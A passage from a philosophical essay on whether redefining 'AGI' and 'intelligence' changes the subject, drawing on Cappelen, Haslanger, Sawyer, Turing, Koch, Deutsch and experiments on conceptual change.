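Defenders of redesign have several replies to Strawson. In a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), Cappelen argues that people can say the same thing, and talk about the same topic, even when their words differ somewhat in meaning. If two people say "Jill is smart", one may be comparing Jill with her classmates and the other with the whole population. The contents of their sentences differ a little, but we can still truthfully report that both said that Jill is smart. He thinks this also happens over time. The meaning of "family" has changed, but people who used the word a century ago were talking about families, as people who use it now are.

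Both redesigns of "AGI" pass this test easily. If one person says "AGI is possible" with learning efficiency in mind and another says it with economic output in mind, we would normally report that both think AGI is possible. But almost anything passes. We would also report that Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, whether he meant a machine that can start a billion-dollar company or something else, and that may show only that we are repeating his word. There must be some limit, since using "cow" for foxes wouldn't improve the concept of a cow. Cappelen, however, treats sameness of topic as basic and doesn't try to define it, and Koch and colleagues report that critics find some of his claims hard to assess for that reason.

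Even if Cappelen is right, his reply doesn't make the argument about emergency measures valid. Suppose Jill is smart for a ten-year-old, and people who are smart by the standards of a physics department can follow a lecture on quantum mechanics. It doesn't follow that Jill can. The two uses of "smart" share a topic in Cappelen's sense, but that isn't enough to make the inference valid. His reply is a fair defence against the charge of changing the subject, but it doesn't justify carrying old conclusions over to a new definition.

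### Keeping the same job

Haslanger offers a stricter test in the same volume. In the United States, she writes, "family" long meant a husband, his wife of the same race, and her biological children. It now also covers adoptive families, single parents and same-sex couples with children. The concept has kept its role in organising domestic life, such as who raises children and who inherits property. Haslanger suggests that this role may be what is essential to the concept, so that its content can change without the concept being replaced. Similarly, baseball is still baseball after a rule change. Michael Prinzing also argues that a concept can survive revision if it keeps its function.

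This reply gives a more informative answer about "AGI", because the word served at least two purposes early on. Goertzel's group used it to distinguish their goal from research on specialised programs. The learning-efficiency definition still serves that purpose well, since a chess program doesn't meet it however well it plays. Gubrud used the word to discuss what machines might do in industry and war, and the economic definition serves the industrial half of that purpose. Each redesign therefore keeps the subject if judged by one purpose and partly loses it if judged by the other.

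Cappelen objects that people have purposes when they use words, but concepts themselves don't. Haslanger answers that parts of a social system can have functions that nobody intended. For example, the gendered division of labour functions to keep women's wages low. She seems right, but one function of "AGI" today is to attract investment, and a new definition that attracted just as much would pass the test of preserving that function, whatever it referred to.

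Someone therefore has to decide which of a concept's jobs are worth keeping. Thomasson allows for this, since one of her reasons for reforming a concept is that it does a job we don't endorse. Haslanger also accepts that values play a part in the decision, and doubts that there is a single best interpretation of how people have used a word. But then people with different values can disagree about whether a redesign has changed the subject without either side making a mistake.

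Two terms can also serve the same function without having the same subject. A canary and a gas detector can both warn miners about gas, but someone with a question about canaries won't find the answer in the detector's manual. Haslanger agrees that nobody could reasonably interpret our past talk of water as talk of beer, and she doesn't go so far as to claim that every concept's function is essential to it.

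The functional reply helps most with the emergency argument when the term's job is to give warning. If people design a definition to pick out whatever would make emergency measures necessary, the missing premise has a good chance of being true. They would still have to check, because a definition can fail to do what it was designed to do.

### A changed meaning for an unchanged concept

In Shakespeare's time, "meat" meant food in general. If someone from that time insisted that an apple is meat, and someone today denied it, they could settle the dispute by giving each meaning its own label. Sarah Sawyer, another contributor to Burgess and colleagues' volume, contrasts this with "whale", a word once used by people who thought whales were fish. Separate labels for the ancient and modern meanings wouldn't end their disagreement with people today, because both sides have views about the same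 animals and at most one of them is right.

Sawyer separates a word's meaning from the concept it expresses. The meaning depends on how the community uses the word, so it changes when the community's theories change. The concept depends on the thing in the world that people are thinking about, so it can stay the same even when the meaning changes. On this view, a good redesign answers the old question because it gives a better account of the same subject. The distinction also explains why we say people discovered that whales are not fish, and didn't just change how they used the word "fish."

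The learning-efficiency definition could be a case like "whale". When Chollet says that Deep Blue's skill at chess wasn't intelligence, he may be correcting a mistake about intelligence, as zoologists corrected one about whales. The economic definition looks more like "meat". If doing most paid work and learning like a human had separate labels, OpenAI and a critic could probably agree that they are different things.

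But Sawyer's reply works only if the concept is about something real, and nobody in 1997 could point at an AGI the way ancient sailors could point at whales. Speakers in 1997 could point at humans, whose general intelligence might fix what the concept is about, but the pluralists Oldenburg and colleagues describe deny that humans have any such single property. Sawyer also accepts that it isn't always obvious whether two speakers are talking about the same thing. So Chollet might be replacing the old concept while believing he is correcting mistakes about it.

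Her view also changes what is wrong with the emergency argument. If "AGI" expresses the same concept in both premises, the argument is valid after all, but its second premise may be false, because a system can meet a new definition of AGI without falling under the concept. Sawyer asks us to suppose that in 1800 people standardly defined rape as something that could happen only outside marriage. "Rape can occur in marriage" would still have been true then, although it would have broken the linguistic rules of the time. A laboratory's definition of AGI could be standard and still wrong in the same way, so the laboratory needs the same evidence as before, but now to support its second premise.

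### Arguing about what the word should cover

Cappelen imagines an all-knowing god telling us that the word "torture", as we use it, doesn't cover waterboarding. He thinks the debate over whether waterboarding is torture would almost certainly continue. Koch and colleagues report a similar example from Jennifer Nado, in which we learn that "marriage" refers only to unions of a man and a woman. Nado expects that campaigners would keep trying to persuade people to classify same-sex couples as married.

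David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell conclude from disputes like these that people can genuinely disagree even if they mean different things by a word. They may be disagreeing about how to use the word, which can be worth arguing about. This is metalinguistic negotiation, and it offers a different kind of reply to Strawson.

Suppose one person denies that GPT-6 Astra is AGI because it needed so much training, and another says it is AGI because it can do so much paid work. On this account, they disagree about which property deserves the attention, money and alarm that "AGI" attracts, so they aren't simply talking past each other. This would explain why people often feel there is still something to argue about even after each side has defined its terms.

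Strawson could fairly say that anyone who gives this reply concedes his point. Someone who asks whether AGI has arrived usually wants to know about the machine, but a negotiation ends with a decision about a word. It is also risky to tell people they are negotiating when they believe they are disputing facts, because some of them may be right, particularly if they would still disagree about what Astra can do.

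If we read the second premise as a proposal to give this system the label that justifies emergency measures, the emergency argument becomes circular. We should accept the proposal only if the system warrants such measures, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

### When continuity doesn't matter

A redesigner can sometimes admit to changing the subject without abandoning the project. Thomasson points out that people often introduce terms such as "website" or "human rights" for new purposes, and nobody minds that these don't answer an older question. Haslanger thinks it sometimes makes no difference whether we have changed a concept or adopted a new one, but that continuity is valuable when we want to admit an error. People who didn't count forced sex between husband and wife as rape were wrong about rape, and we couldn't say so if they had just been using a different concept.

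A laboratory comparing training methods can measure learning efficiency, and a labour ministry planning for unemployment can measure how much paid work machines do. Neither measurement depends on what "AGI" meant in 1997 or on conclusions from the older debate.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes a measure of intelligence and considers the objection that this merely redefines the word. It replies that if intelligence is a natural kind, the measure captures it, and if it isn't, the measure still picks out a real physical quantity that helps explain things. The second claim is reasonable, but the first needs more support, because a measure can pick out a real quantity that isn't intelligence.

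But anyone who takes this line has little reason to keep the old word. If they keep it, readers will connect the old hopes and warnings with the new concept, and will again be tempted by the emergency argument. They wouldn't be tempted if the laboratory announced only that its system "acquires skills as efficiently as a human". Cappelen defends keeping old words because limited creatures like us rely on them to tell when a conversation is still about the same topic. This is a good reason to keep the word when the topic is the same, but relying on the word will mislead people if the topic has changed.

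### Turing's substitution

Alan Turing faced the same objection thirteen years before Strawson put it to Carnap. His 1950 paper begins with the question "Can machines think?", and Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, interprets the rest of the paper as an attempt to revise a concept instead of analysing it. Turing refused to answer the question by appealing to common usage, because that would require something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about whether a machine could do well in his imitation game.

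Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted that he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate. Miłkowski infers that Turing thought his test was still about machine thinking. Turing also left the verdict to ordinary judgement, proposing in a 1952 radio discussion a jury whose members were not experts on machines.

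Whether the substitution worked depends on which old question we have in mind. Miłkowski notes that Turing often did not distinguish "Can machines think?" from "Do machines think?". The first is about whether a thinking machine is conceivable. Descartes held that no mechanism could use words as we do to declare our thoughts, and Wittgenstein thought that talk of a machine thinking seemed nonsensical, like asking what colour the number 3 is. A reader who can imagine a machine passing the test, and would then be willing to say that it thinks, has some reason to disagree with both. The test could therefore help with the first question before anyone had built a machine that could pass it.

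It did much less for the second question. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025, but this could not persuade critics such as Feser and Vannacci, who don't accept that behaviour is enough. Turing hoped that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but the claim is still disputed in 2026.

Turing had more success redefining "computable". Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of what a person could calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Turing replaced it with a precise definition based on an abstract machine. His definition met little resistance, and others turned out to be mathematically equivalent to it. When several people start from the same informal idea and reach equivalent definitions, that is good evidence that the definitions capture the idea. The redesigned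 definitions of "AGI", by contrast, rank systems differently, so at least some of them probably no longer address the original question.

Some scholars doubt how much the label "conceptual engineering" explains here. One referee of an earlier draft of Miłkowski's paper asked what notion of intelligence Turing had started with, what was wrong with it and how he changed it. Another asked what purposes the new concept was meant to serve. Miłkowski answers in the published paper that Turing wanted to make room for the idea that thinking could be mechanical, so that others could study it. Turing was remarkably successful in this aim, but it is more modest than finding out whether a particular machine thinks.

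### Moving the goalposts

People make a complaint similar to Strawson's when they accuse someone of moving the goalposts, usually by raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. The article adds that chess suddenly mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test barely made the news.

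Some definitions set a standard that changes over time. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes Elaine Rich's description of AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are better "at the moment". By that definition, work on beating the world chess champion was AI in 1996 but no longer AI by the end of 1997, although the definition hadn't changed. This is a reasonable way to describe a research field, which is always working on what it can't yet do. But it is useless for deciding when AI has been achieved, because a task stops counting once people are no longer better at it than computers.

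Turing accepted something similar about intelligence itself. He wrote that one person could regard an object as intelligent while another did not, because the second had worked out the rules of its behaviour. This is a plausible account of how people judge intelligence, but if it were the standard for intelligence, a machine could become less intelligent when someone published an explanation of how it works.

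A skill can also lose its status for the more ordinary reason that a machine makes it widely available. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) points out that people still value correct arithmetic but care less about whether a person can do it unaided, because calculators are easily available. If we use "intelligent" partly to pick out people with rare and useful abilities, we will naturally stop using it for abilities that anyone can get from a cheap device. That changes what the word covers, but the change isn't dishonest.

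Accusing a critic of changing the standard is serious only when the critic hides the change. Suppose a critic said in 2015 that passing a certain test would prove general intelligence, and a machine has now passed it. The critic may withdraw the claim and explain why a machine without general intelligence passed. This corrects a bad test, much as doctors would drop a blood test after finding that healthy people also test positive. Or the critic may demand a harder test and never mention the first one. It helps to ask whether anyone raised the objection before the machine passed, whether the critic would apply it to people too, and what the critic would now accept as success.

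| Change | Correction or disguised change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chess stops counting as proof of intelligence | Mostly a correction | Deep Blue won by search and built-in knowledge, and could do nothing else |
| Turing's test stops counting | Depends on the critic | The objection that behaviour isn't enough is decades old, but anyone who used to accept the test owes an explanation |
| A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count as AGI | Neither | ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI |
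| "AGI" comes to mean superintelligence | Mostly a disguised change | It raises the required level without showing that the human level was a mistake |
| "AGI" comes to mean creating a billion-dollar company | Mostly a disguised change | It drops the requirement of breadth without explaining why |

Sceptics can move the goalposts further away, but the last row shows that people can also move them closer. Companies that sell AI have an obvious motive to do so.

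The imagined visitor from 1995 is weaker evidence than it seems. The visitor might well call today's systems intelligent at first, having never met anything but a human that could hold a conversation. But we would want to know what the visitor thought after using the systems for a month and seeing them fail. If the visitor then decided they weren't intelligent, he or she might still be applying the same standard.

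### Experiments on what people count as human

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction. A critic with this motive could still have a good argument, but the motive would be a reason to examine it more carefully. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments that Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, ran on a closely related idea.

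They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

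Santoro and Monin then divided about 800 people into two groups, one of which read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" while the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. In a further experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The project included five studies with 5,111 participants in total.

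This is good evidence that news about AI can change what people emphasise about being human, at least for a short time. Santoro and Monin also expected people to downgrade the attributes that machines share, but participants who read about AI still considered logic and language as essential as before. The study therefore only partly supports the usual charge that people stop valuing an ability once a machine has it. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human without thinking any less of a machine's intelligence.

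Attitudes may have changed since Santoro and Monin did their study. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI.

A later set of studies, reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people who see social and emotional abilities in an AI system tend to credit it with a humanlike mind. They then judge actual people, including employees, as less human, and may treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the system had abilities incompatible with being human, which led people to contrast it with humans instead. Meeting a capable machine therefore doesn't always lead people to defend human distinctiveness.

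None of these studies asked people to set a standard for intelligence and then tracked how they responded when a machine met it. Researchers could test the charge of moving the goalposts more directly by recording what people say would count as AGI, waiting until a system does it, and asking the same people again. They would also need to ask for reasons, since a changed answer could be an evasion or a correction.

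## Can anyone change what the terms mean in public use?

A new definition of "AGI" could keep the same subject as the old one, meet all of Carnap's requirements and still make no difference if hardly anyone used it. Philosophers have proposed better definitions of many words, but it is hard to find a case where a philosopher deliberately changed how the public speaks. Some philosophers think this is to be expected, for reasons that begin with a theory of what gives words their meanings.

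### Meanings that depend on the world

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a liquid called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, so people on both planets had the same ideas about what they called "water". Putnam concluded that the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

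This is an argument for semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (Koch 2018) describes the main candidates. For Putnam, these facts include the chemistry of the local water. For Saul Kripke, they include a word's history, which starts when someone names a thing and continues as each new speaker intends to use the name as the previous one did. Tyler Burge adds the beliefs of experts. Internalists hold instead that speakers' own mental states settle what their words mean.

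If internalists are right, a group of people who decide to mean learning efficiency by "intelligence" succeed more or less immediately, but if externalists are right, the word might keep its old meaning even if everybody made that decision. In the resulting challenge that Koch sets out, externalism is true of many words that conceptual engineers want to change, and if it is true of a word, we can't control what that word means and so can't re-engineer it.

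Putnam thought externalism applied not only to names and natural kinds such as water and gold but to most nouns, even "pencil", and Haslanger extends it to social categories. It fits "intelligence" well if the word names a single process that science could discover, as realists believe, but it fits "AGI" less well because several definitions of AGI describe a goal someone has set. The externalist challenge also applies only to attempts to change the meaning of an existing word. Toner's phrase "self-sufficient AI" avoids it because the phrase has no long-established meaning to replace.

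### Cappelen's pessimism

In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen says that the processes that change meanings are mostly too messy and unstable for us to understand, and that even if we understood them, no person or group could do much to direct them. His chapter in Burgess and colleagues' volume gives some of the reasons. People introduced many words long ago, in circumstances that nobody recorded. Later speakers passed them on, and sometimes what a word referred to shifted. Also, if meaning depends on the whole pattern of a word's use, there is no formula for getting from the pattern to the meaning.

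He thinks internalism wouldn't necessarily restore control over meaning. A word's meaning might depend on things in my head that I can't change. Even if it depends on my intentions, it might not be what I intend.

"AGI" avoids the first of these difficulties, because anyone can still read how Gubrud explained the term in his 1997 paper. But knowing how a term began doesn't let anyone control how people use it now.

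Cappelen still thinks we should try to improve our concepts. He compares this to talking about crime in Baltimore or poverty in Bangladesh, which has almost no effect on either. He says even his campaign about speed bumps in his own street failed. Yet people reasonably go on thinking about how things should be.

Koch finds this defence unconvincing. A plan that nobody yet knows how to carry out can be valuable because it gives people something to work towards, but it is much harder to see the value of a plan that we know nobody can carry out. Cappelen's examples also support less than he needs. One philosopher's opinions may not affect crime in Baltimore, but a city government's decisions can, so the comparison suggests that individuals have little control over meanings and leaves open whether large or powerful groups have more. *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020) disputes a different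 part of Cappelen's case, the claim that reference is radically inscrutable, and argues that his most radical conclusions fail without it.

### Deutsch's dilemma

Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, thinks the problem doesn't depend on externalism. He distinguishes what a speaker means by a word from what the word itself means. If I announce that for the next minute I will use "dog" to mean cats, and then say that dogs purr, I mean that cats purr, but the English word "dog" still refers to dogs. Deutsch thinks that even if I gathered followers who spoke this way for years, we would change only what we meant by the word.

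He accepts that words change meaning, as "meat" did. But nobody knows how many speakers have to adopt a new use, or for how long, before the word's meaning changes. Conceptual engineers therefore face a dilemma. They can try to change the public language without knowing how, or they can stipulate a meaning for their own purposes, which is easy but achieves very little.

Both halves of the dilemma apply to "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues can make the term mean a score of 100% in their own paper by stipulating it, but this doesn't change what Jensen Huang's audience understands when he announces that AGI has arrived.

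Eklund (2024) replies in *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation* that stipulation can do more than Deutsch allows. Philosophers have always coined technical terms, usually to help with a question they were already asking, but a new term can also lead people to ask a different question. If Chollet persuades a laboratory to study how efficiently its systems learn, he has achieved something regardless of what "intelligence" means in English.

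Eklund also distinguishes using a concept from discussing it. People can debate whether Haslanger's concept of a woman would be better than the ordinary one without adopting hers, and a parliamentary committee could compare definitions of AGI in the same way. This distinction is a good defence of redesigning terms for research, but it is less helpful to someone who worries about how the public understands a headline.

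### What a reformer of "AGI" could do

Koch himself answers the externalist challenge by distinguishing several kinds of control. People have immediate control over which letter they type next, but only long-range control over their weight, because changing it takes many actions over a long time. Groups can also have control that no single member has. Voters together decide an election, and humanity has collective long-range control over its carbon emissions. Koch argues that we also have collective long-range control over meanings, and that this is enough to make conceptual engineering worthwhile.

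Koch's example continues the Twin Earth story. Mary travels there in 1750, sees a lake and mistakenly calls it "water". She and other settlers then spend their lives drinking XYZ and swimming in it. By the time she is old, her word "water" refers to XYZ. Koch explains the change with a theory from Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. Michael Devitt's similar theory allows for an intermediate period when the word refers partly to each liquid.

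Koch gives no timescale, but a simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the process depends on. Suppose that each year people forget a fifth of what they associate with "AGI" and replace it with what they have heard recently. If everything they hear follows the new use, that use becomes the source of most of their associations in the fourth year. If 60% of what they hear follows it, this happens in the ninth year. If half or less does, it never happens, however long the reformers persist. In this model, the reformers' share of the conversation matters more than their persistence, and the companies that sell AI have a large share.

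Applying this to "AGI" is complicated because Mary has contact with actual XYZ, while people dispute whether any AGI exists. Koch has a second method for cases where contact can't change a word's meaning. To get people to use "woman" in Haslanger's sense, which applies to nearly the same people as the old one, reformers would have to change the descriptions that speakers associate with the word. Reformers of "AGI" could likewise change how people describe it before people agree that any AGI exists.

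Contact may matter more once people regularly apply the term to particular systems. Koch and colleagues explain that, under his method, speakers collectively misuse a word until its meaning shifts. Huang's announcement could therefore have been false in September 2026, and the same sentence could later become true because enough people kept calling the machines AGI, even if the machines had not improved.

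Mark Pinder would start by changing what speakers mean by a word, without trying to change the word's own meaning. He imagines a soccer pundit who says she will use "statistician" for a certain kind of nerdy fan, and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians. Her audience understands her, and she doesn't need a theory of meaning to know she has succeeded. On this approach, anyone who writes a paper, law or contract about AGI would define the term at the start and stick to that definition.

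Deutsch would call this the easy half of his dilemma. Pinder thinks it covers most of what conceptual engineers want, including Haslanger's project, which he interprets as introducing a theoretical term to help people see injustices they had missed. Sigurd Jorem, who also works with speaker-meaning, is less optimistic that it can account for the more ambitious projects. The trouble with "AGI" is that people repeat the word without its definition. A journalist can quote a paper's conclusion that a system is AGI and leave out how the paper defines the term.

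Christian Nimtz proposes changing social norms. Guido Löhr and Thomasson hold the related view that conceptual engineers should try to change what speakers are entitled to say and infer. On Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, changing a norm usually means changing people's beliefs and what they expect of one another. A reformer would try to persuade newspaper editors, conference reviewers and lawyers not to accept any claim about AGI that came without a definition.

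An advantage of this norm is that people wouldn't have to agree on which definition is best. Greg Brockman could still have welcomed journalists to the AGI era, but they would have expected him to give a criterion and reported that he didn't. The weakness is that companies that benefit from vagueness have a reason to break the norm, and the embarrassment might not harm them much.

Edouard Machery thinks conceptual engineers don't need to discuss meaning. In his view, they care about how people sort things and reason about them. He uses "concept" in the psychological sense, to mean the information that comes to mind by default when someone thinks about a thing. Isaac (2021), in *Which Concept of Concept for Conceptual Engineering?*, also prefers the psychological notion, because it makes the method easier to apply to real cases. On this view, a reformer can change a concept by adding information,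 removing it, or changing what people think of first. If "AGI" makes people think of a conscious robot, a reformer would try to make them think of breadth of ability instead.

Eugen Fischer's *Conceptual control* (2020) argues that when people read a familiar word in a new sense, they automatically fill in details from the word's stereotype and can't fully control this. Fischer therefore advises against new senses that require people to suppress features of a more dominant sense. Google DeepMind's label "Emerging AGI" for the chatbots of 2023 looks risky by this standard, because readers who associate AGI with human-level ability have to keep reminding themselves that the label doesn't imply it.

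If Machery is right, externalism is much less of a threat. Jared Riggs imagines a philosopher who wants "justified" to mean something like "defensible to one's peers", and gets everyone to use it that way. If an externalist then proved that the word's meaning had never changed, the philosopher would have no reason to be disappointed. The same seems true of "AGI" in public debate, where the harm comes from the conclusions people draw. The word's meaning matters more in a law or a contract, because a court may have to decide what it is. But drafters can stipulate a definition, so Pinder's method works best in these documents.

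### "Intelligence" is harder to redesign than "AGI"

These methods won't work equally well on every word. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, calls a concept generic if people use it in many settings or for many purposes, and specific if it has a definite function in a particular setting. "Control" is generic and "meaningful human control", which engineers and philosophers use for self-driving cars, is specific, though the difference is one of degree.

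Ibo van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard to redesign. Such concepts have no single function against which to judge a new version. They are tied to so many other concepts that nobody can change one alone. Their meanings are largely beyond a conceptual engineer's control, partly because people often can't say what they mean by them. It is also unclear who would have the authority to change them.

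Brain death shows how a specific concept can succeed where a generic one would probably fail. Van de Poel thinks the concept caught on because the Harvard committee that proposed it didn't try to work out a new account of life or death.

"Intelligence" is one of the most generic concepts, closely connected to ideas about merit, education and responsibility. A new definition that suited machine learning would affect all of these if people adopted it everywhere. On van de Poel's account, nobody can design such a concept the way an engineer designs a car. People can only intervene in the larger system, as a government does with transport, and hope that the concept changes as a result. Gatley's campaign to persuade teachers to stop calling pupils intelligent is one such intervention.

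"AGI" began as a fairly specific concept, the name of one group's research goal. Van de Poel notes that a specific concept can become more generic as people use it in new settings and for new purposes, and this happened to "AGI". By 2026 the term had appeared in a commercial contract, wargames for policymakers and company publicity. It should still be easier to redesign than "intelligence", because fewer people depend on it and it has fewer connections to the rest of the language, but it was probably easier in 2008 than it is now. Because it contains the word "intelligence", anyone who redefines it also has to contend with what people already associate with that word.

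A generic concept and a specific version of it can share a name. Van de Poel distinguishes death in general from death as doctors define it for medical and legal purposes. A regulator could similarly define "AGI for the purposes of this Act" without trying to change how people use the term in everyday conversation.

### How "AGI" spread and who lost control of it

The history of "AGI" is evidence both for and against Cappelen's view. Goertzel's group spread the phrase, which shows that a few people can deliberately put a term into use. But hardly anyone was using the phrase for something else, an advantage that reformers of an established word lack.

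The founders didn't keep control of the term "artificial general intelligence". They could correct one another while they were most of its users, but once companies, investors and reporters adopted it, the founders became one group among many. By September 2026 their research association could only object to how Huang and Brockman were using the term. OpenAI has had more influence over it but not full control, since even its own president doesn't keep to the definition in its charter.

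Researchers can change a technical term much more easily than the public can change an everyday one. Grote and Huang think a few influential papers or a new textbook definition may be enough to change a term in machine learning. Their two main conditions for success are that the new concept applies to roughly the same things as the old one and that researchers can turn it into something they can compute or test.

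A concept can be morally appealing and still fail the second condition. Many people think an algorithm should be fair to every combination of groups, such as Black Muslim women as well as women in general. But five characteristics with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, and most datasets contain too few people in many of these combinations for a statistical test. Researchers can relax the test for small groups, but this gives the least protection to people who often need it most.

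Chollet's concept of intelligence met the condition through the ARC benchmark. A benchmark is a good way to spread a concept because researchers can use it without first agreeing with the theory behind it, but this also means the benchmark can spread without the theory. A laboratory that wants a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't have to accept that intelligence is learning efficiency, and a reader who sees the score may never hear of the idea.

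Precise concepts sometimes spread from research into public life without losing their meaning. Differential privacy, for example, is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data will barely change the published statistics. Two numbers set how much change is allowed. Companies and governments have adopted differential privacy, partly because they can use the numbers to negotiate how much privacy to provide. But the phrase was new, and officials who used it had to choose the numbers, whereas anyone can say "AGI" without specifying anything.

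### Experiments on changing people's concepts

Landes and Reuter (2025) observe in *Conceptual Revision in Action* that conceptual engineers have mostly limited their efforts to publishing articles. They mention three successful changes that came from outside the field: the distinction between sex and gender, the new definition of "planet", and the replacement of "gross stress reaction" with "post-traumatic stress disorder". These cases show that deliberate change is possible, but they don't show how often such attempts fail.

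Ethan Landes and Kevin Reuter then tested whether they could themselves change people's concepts. They recruited 1,091 adults in Britain and the United States, and showed 730 of them material explaining either that Pluto is not a planet or that birds are dinosaurs. Some read a text of about 200 words, and others saw a longer explanation with pictures. The other 361 adults saw no material and served as a comparison group.

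Landes and Reuter tested participants later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, because people who are asked about Pluto straight after reading about it can easily guess what answer the researchers want. They posted the survey from a different account and added other questions to it. Half of those who took it did so within about five hours of the first part, and the rest within about three days. The analysis included 548 people who had seen the material.

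| Task | Pluto is not a planet | Birds are dinosaurs |
|---|---|---|
| Sort items into categories | Clear change | Clear change |
| Complete a sentence | Clear change | No significant change |
| List three characteristics | Clear change | No significant change |

Participants who had read about birds were more willing to classify a seagull as a dinosaur. But when asked to say something about dinosaurs in their own words, they were about as likely as the comparison group to say that dinosaurs are extinct. They had learned the new classification without changing what came to mind first. Earlier research with children and students also suggests that scientific concepts suppress everyday ones without replacing them.

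Landes and Reuter suggest three reasons why Pluto was easier. In a second study with 180 people, participants rated Pluto as fairly similar to a typical planet (0.45 on a scale from −3 to 3) and an eagle as unlike a typical dinosaur (−1.17). People may also find it easier to remove something from a category than to add something. Finally, many had already heard the news about Pluto. In the same study, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. The results don't show which of these reasons matters most.

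If the first two reasons are right, some redesigns of "intelligence" and "AGI" will be easier than others. Denying that Deep Blue was intelligent removes something from a category, as with Pluto. Calling a 2023 chatbot an AGI adds something unlike what most people probably imagine, as with birds. Researchers could easily test this in the same way, by giving people one of the definitions, waiting a few days, and asking them in an apparently unrelated survey to list three characteristics of AGI. The comparison group's answers would also show what the public takes the term to mean now.

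The effects in the experiment lasted for hours or days, and nobody knows whether they would last for years. Landes and Reuter also chose topics on which scientists largely agree, so participants had a good reason to accept what they read. Readers have less reason to accept one expert's definition of AGI, because other experts reject it.

Changing one person's concept is also different from changing a community's. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied the second problem in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, using ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members met in changing pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and earned money if they both typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different one. Most of the others switched to the new name if these people made up about a quarter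 or more of the group, but not if they made up less.

This partially answers Deutsch, who said that nobody knows how many speakers a change requires. But the figure of 25% comes from a very favourable setting. The names meant nothing to the participants, nobody profited from keeping the old one, and participants lost money immediately when they failed to match. People use the same word, "AGI", with different meanings, so two of them can talk for an hour without noticing that they disagree. Nothing pushes them towards a common use until something like a contract or an announcement exposes the difference. It would therefore help reformers to expose such differences earlier, and Nimtz's approach would do this if editors and reviewers routinely asked for a definition.

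### AI systems as a source of new concepts

AI models, as well as people, may influence what these words come to mean. At a philosophy conference in July 2026, Lena Wang argued that AI models are themselves conceptual engineers (Wang 2026). Her examples are models that make predictions about people. She says some of them construct social concepts that differ from ours, because developers can't avoid trade-offs when they build a model. Once institutions rely on the models' versions of these concepts, those versions can replace the human ones and even change how people understand themselves.

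Calling a model an engineer stretches the word if engineering means having a purpose and designing something to fit it. Wang's main point holds even if models aren't engineers, because a concept can change without anyone intending it to, as Cappelen would expect.

Her argument is about social groups, but something similar could happen to "AGI" when people ask a chatbot what it means. A chatbot that gave everyone the same definition would have a larger share of the conversation than any philosopher, and by Koch's account that is how meanings shift. Its developer could also choose the definition, which would give a company that sells AI unusually direct influence over the standard for judging its products. But Landes and Reuter found that a short explanation changed how people classified birds, not what they first thought of when they heard the word "dinosaur". A chatbot's definition of AGI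 might have the same limited effect unless people met it repeatedly.

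## Who is entitled to decide what the terms mean?

Even if a chatbot's developer could change what "AGI" means, it might not be entitled to. That depends on whether it is proposing a definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they tied "AGI" to a well-educated adult, certifying that a particular system meets a definition, or revising one, perhaps because a test has become too easy.

Driving tests separate these three powers, and people would not trust a licence if the learner held them all. The government sets the standard, an examiner with no stake in the result decides whether a learner has met it, and changes to the test apply only to people who take it afterwards.

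Proposing a meaning needs the least justification, because a bad proposal does little harm if people can ignore it. Those who certify that a system fits the meaning need competence, access to the system and some independence from its maker. The power to revise the meaning is the easiest to abuse. If a laboratory's system scores 85 on a test with a pass mark of 90, whoever controls the pass mark can lower it to 85 and declare that the system passed, without disputing any of the evidence.

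### Experts and the vote on "planet"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He could still talk about elms because he relied on other people who could tell the difference. Someone buying a gold ring similarly relies on jewellers and chemists. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. It suggests an easy answer for "AGI": the public should use the term and leave it to AI researchers to say what it applies to.

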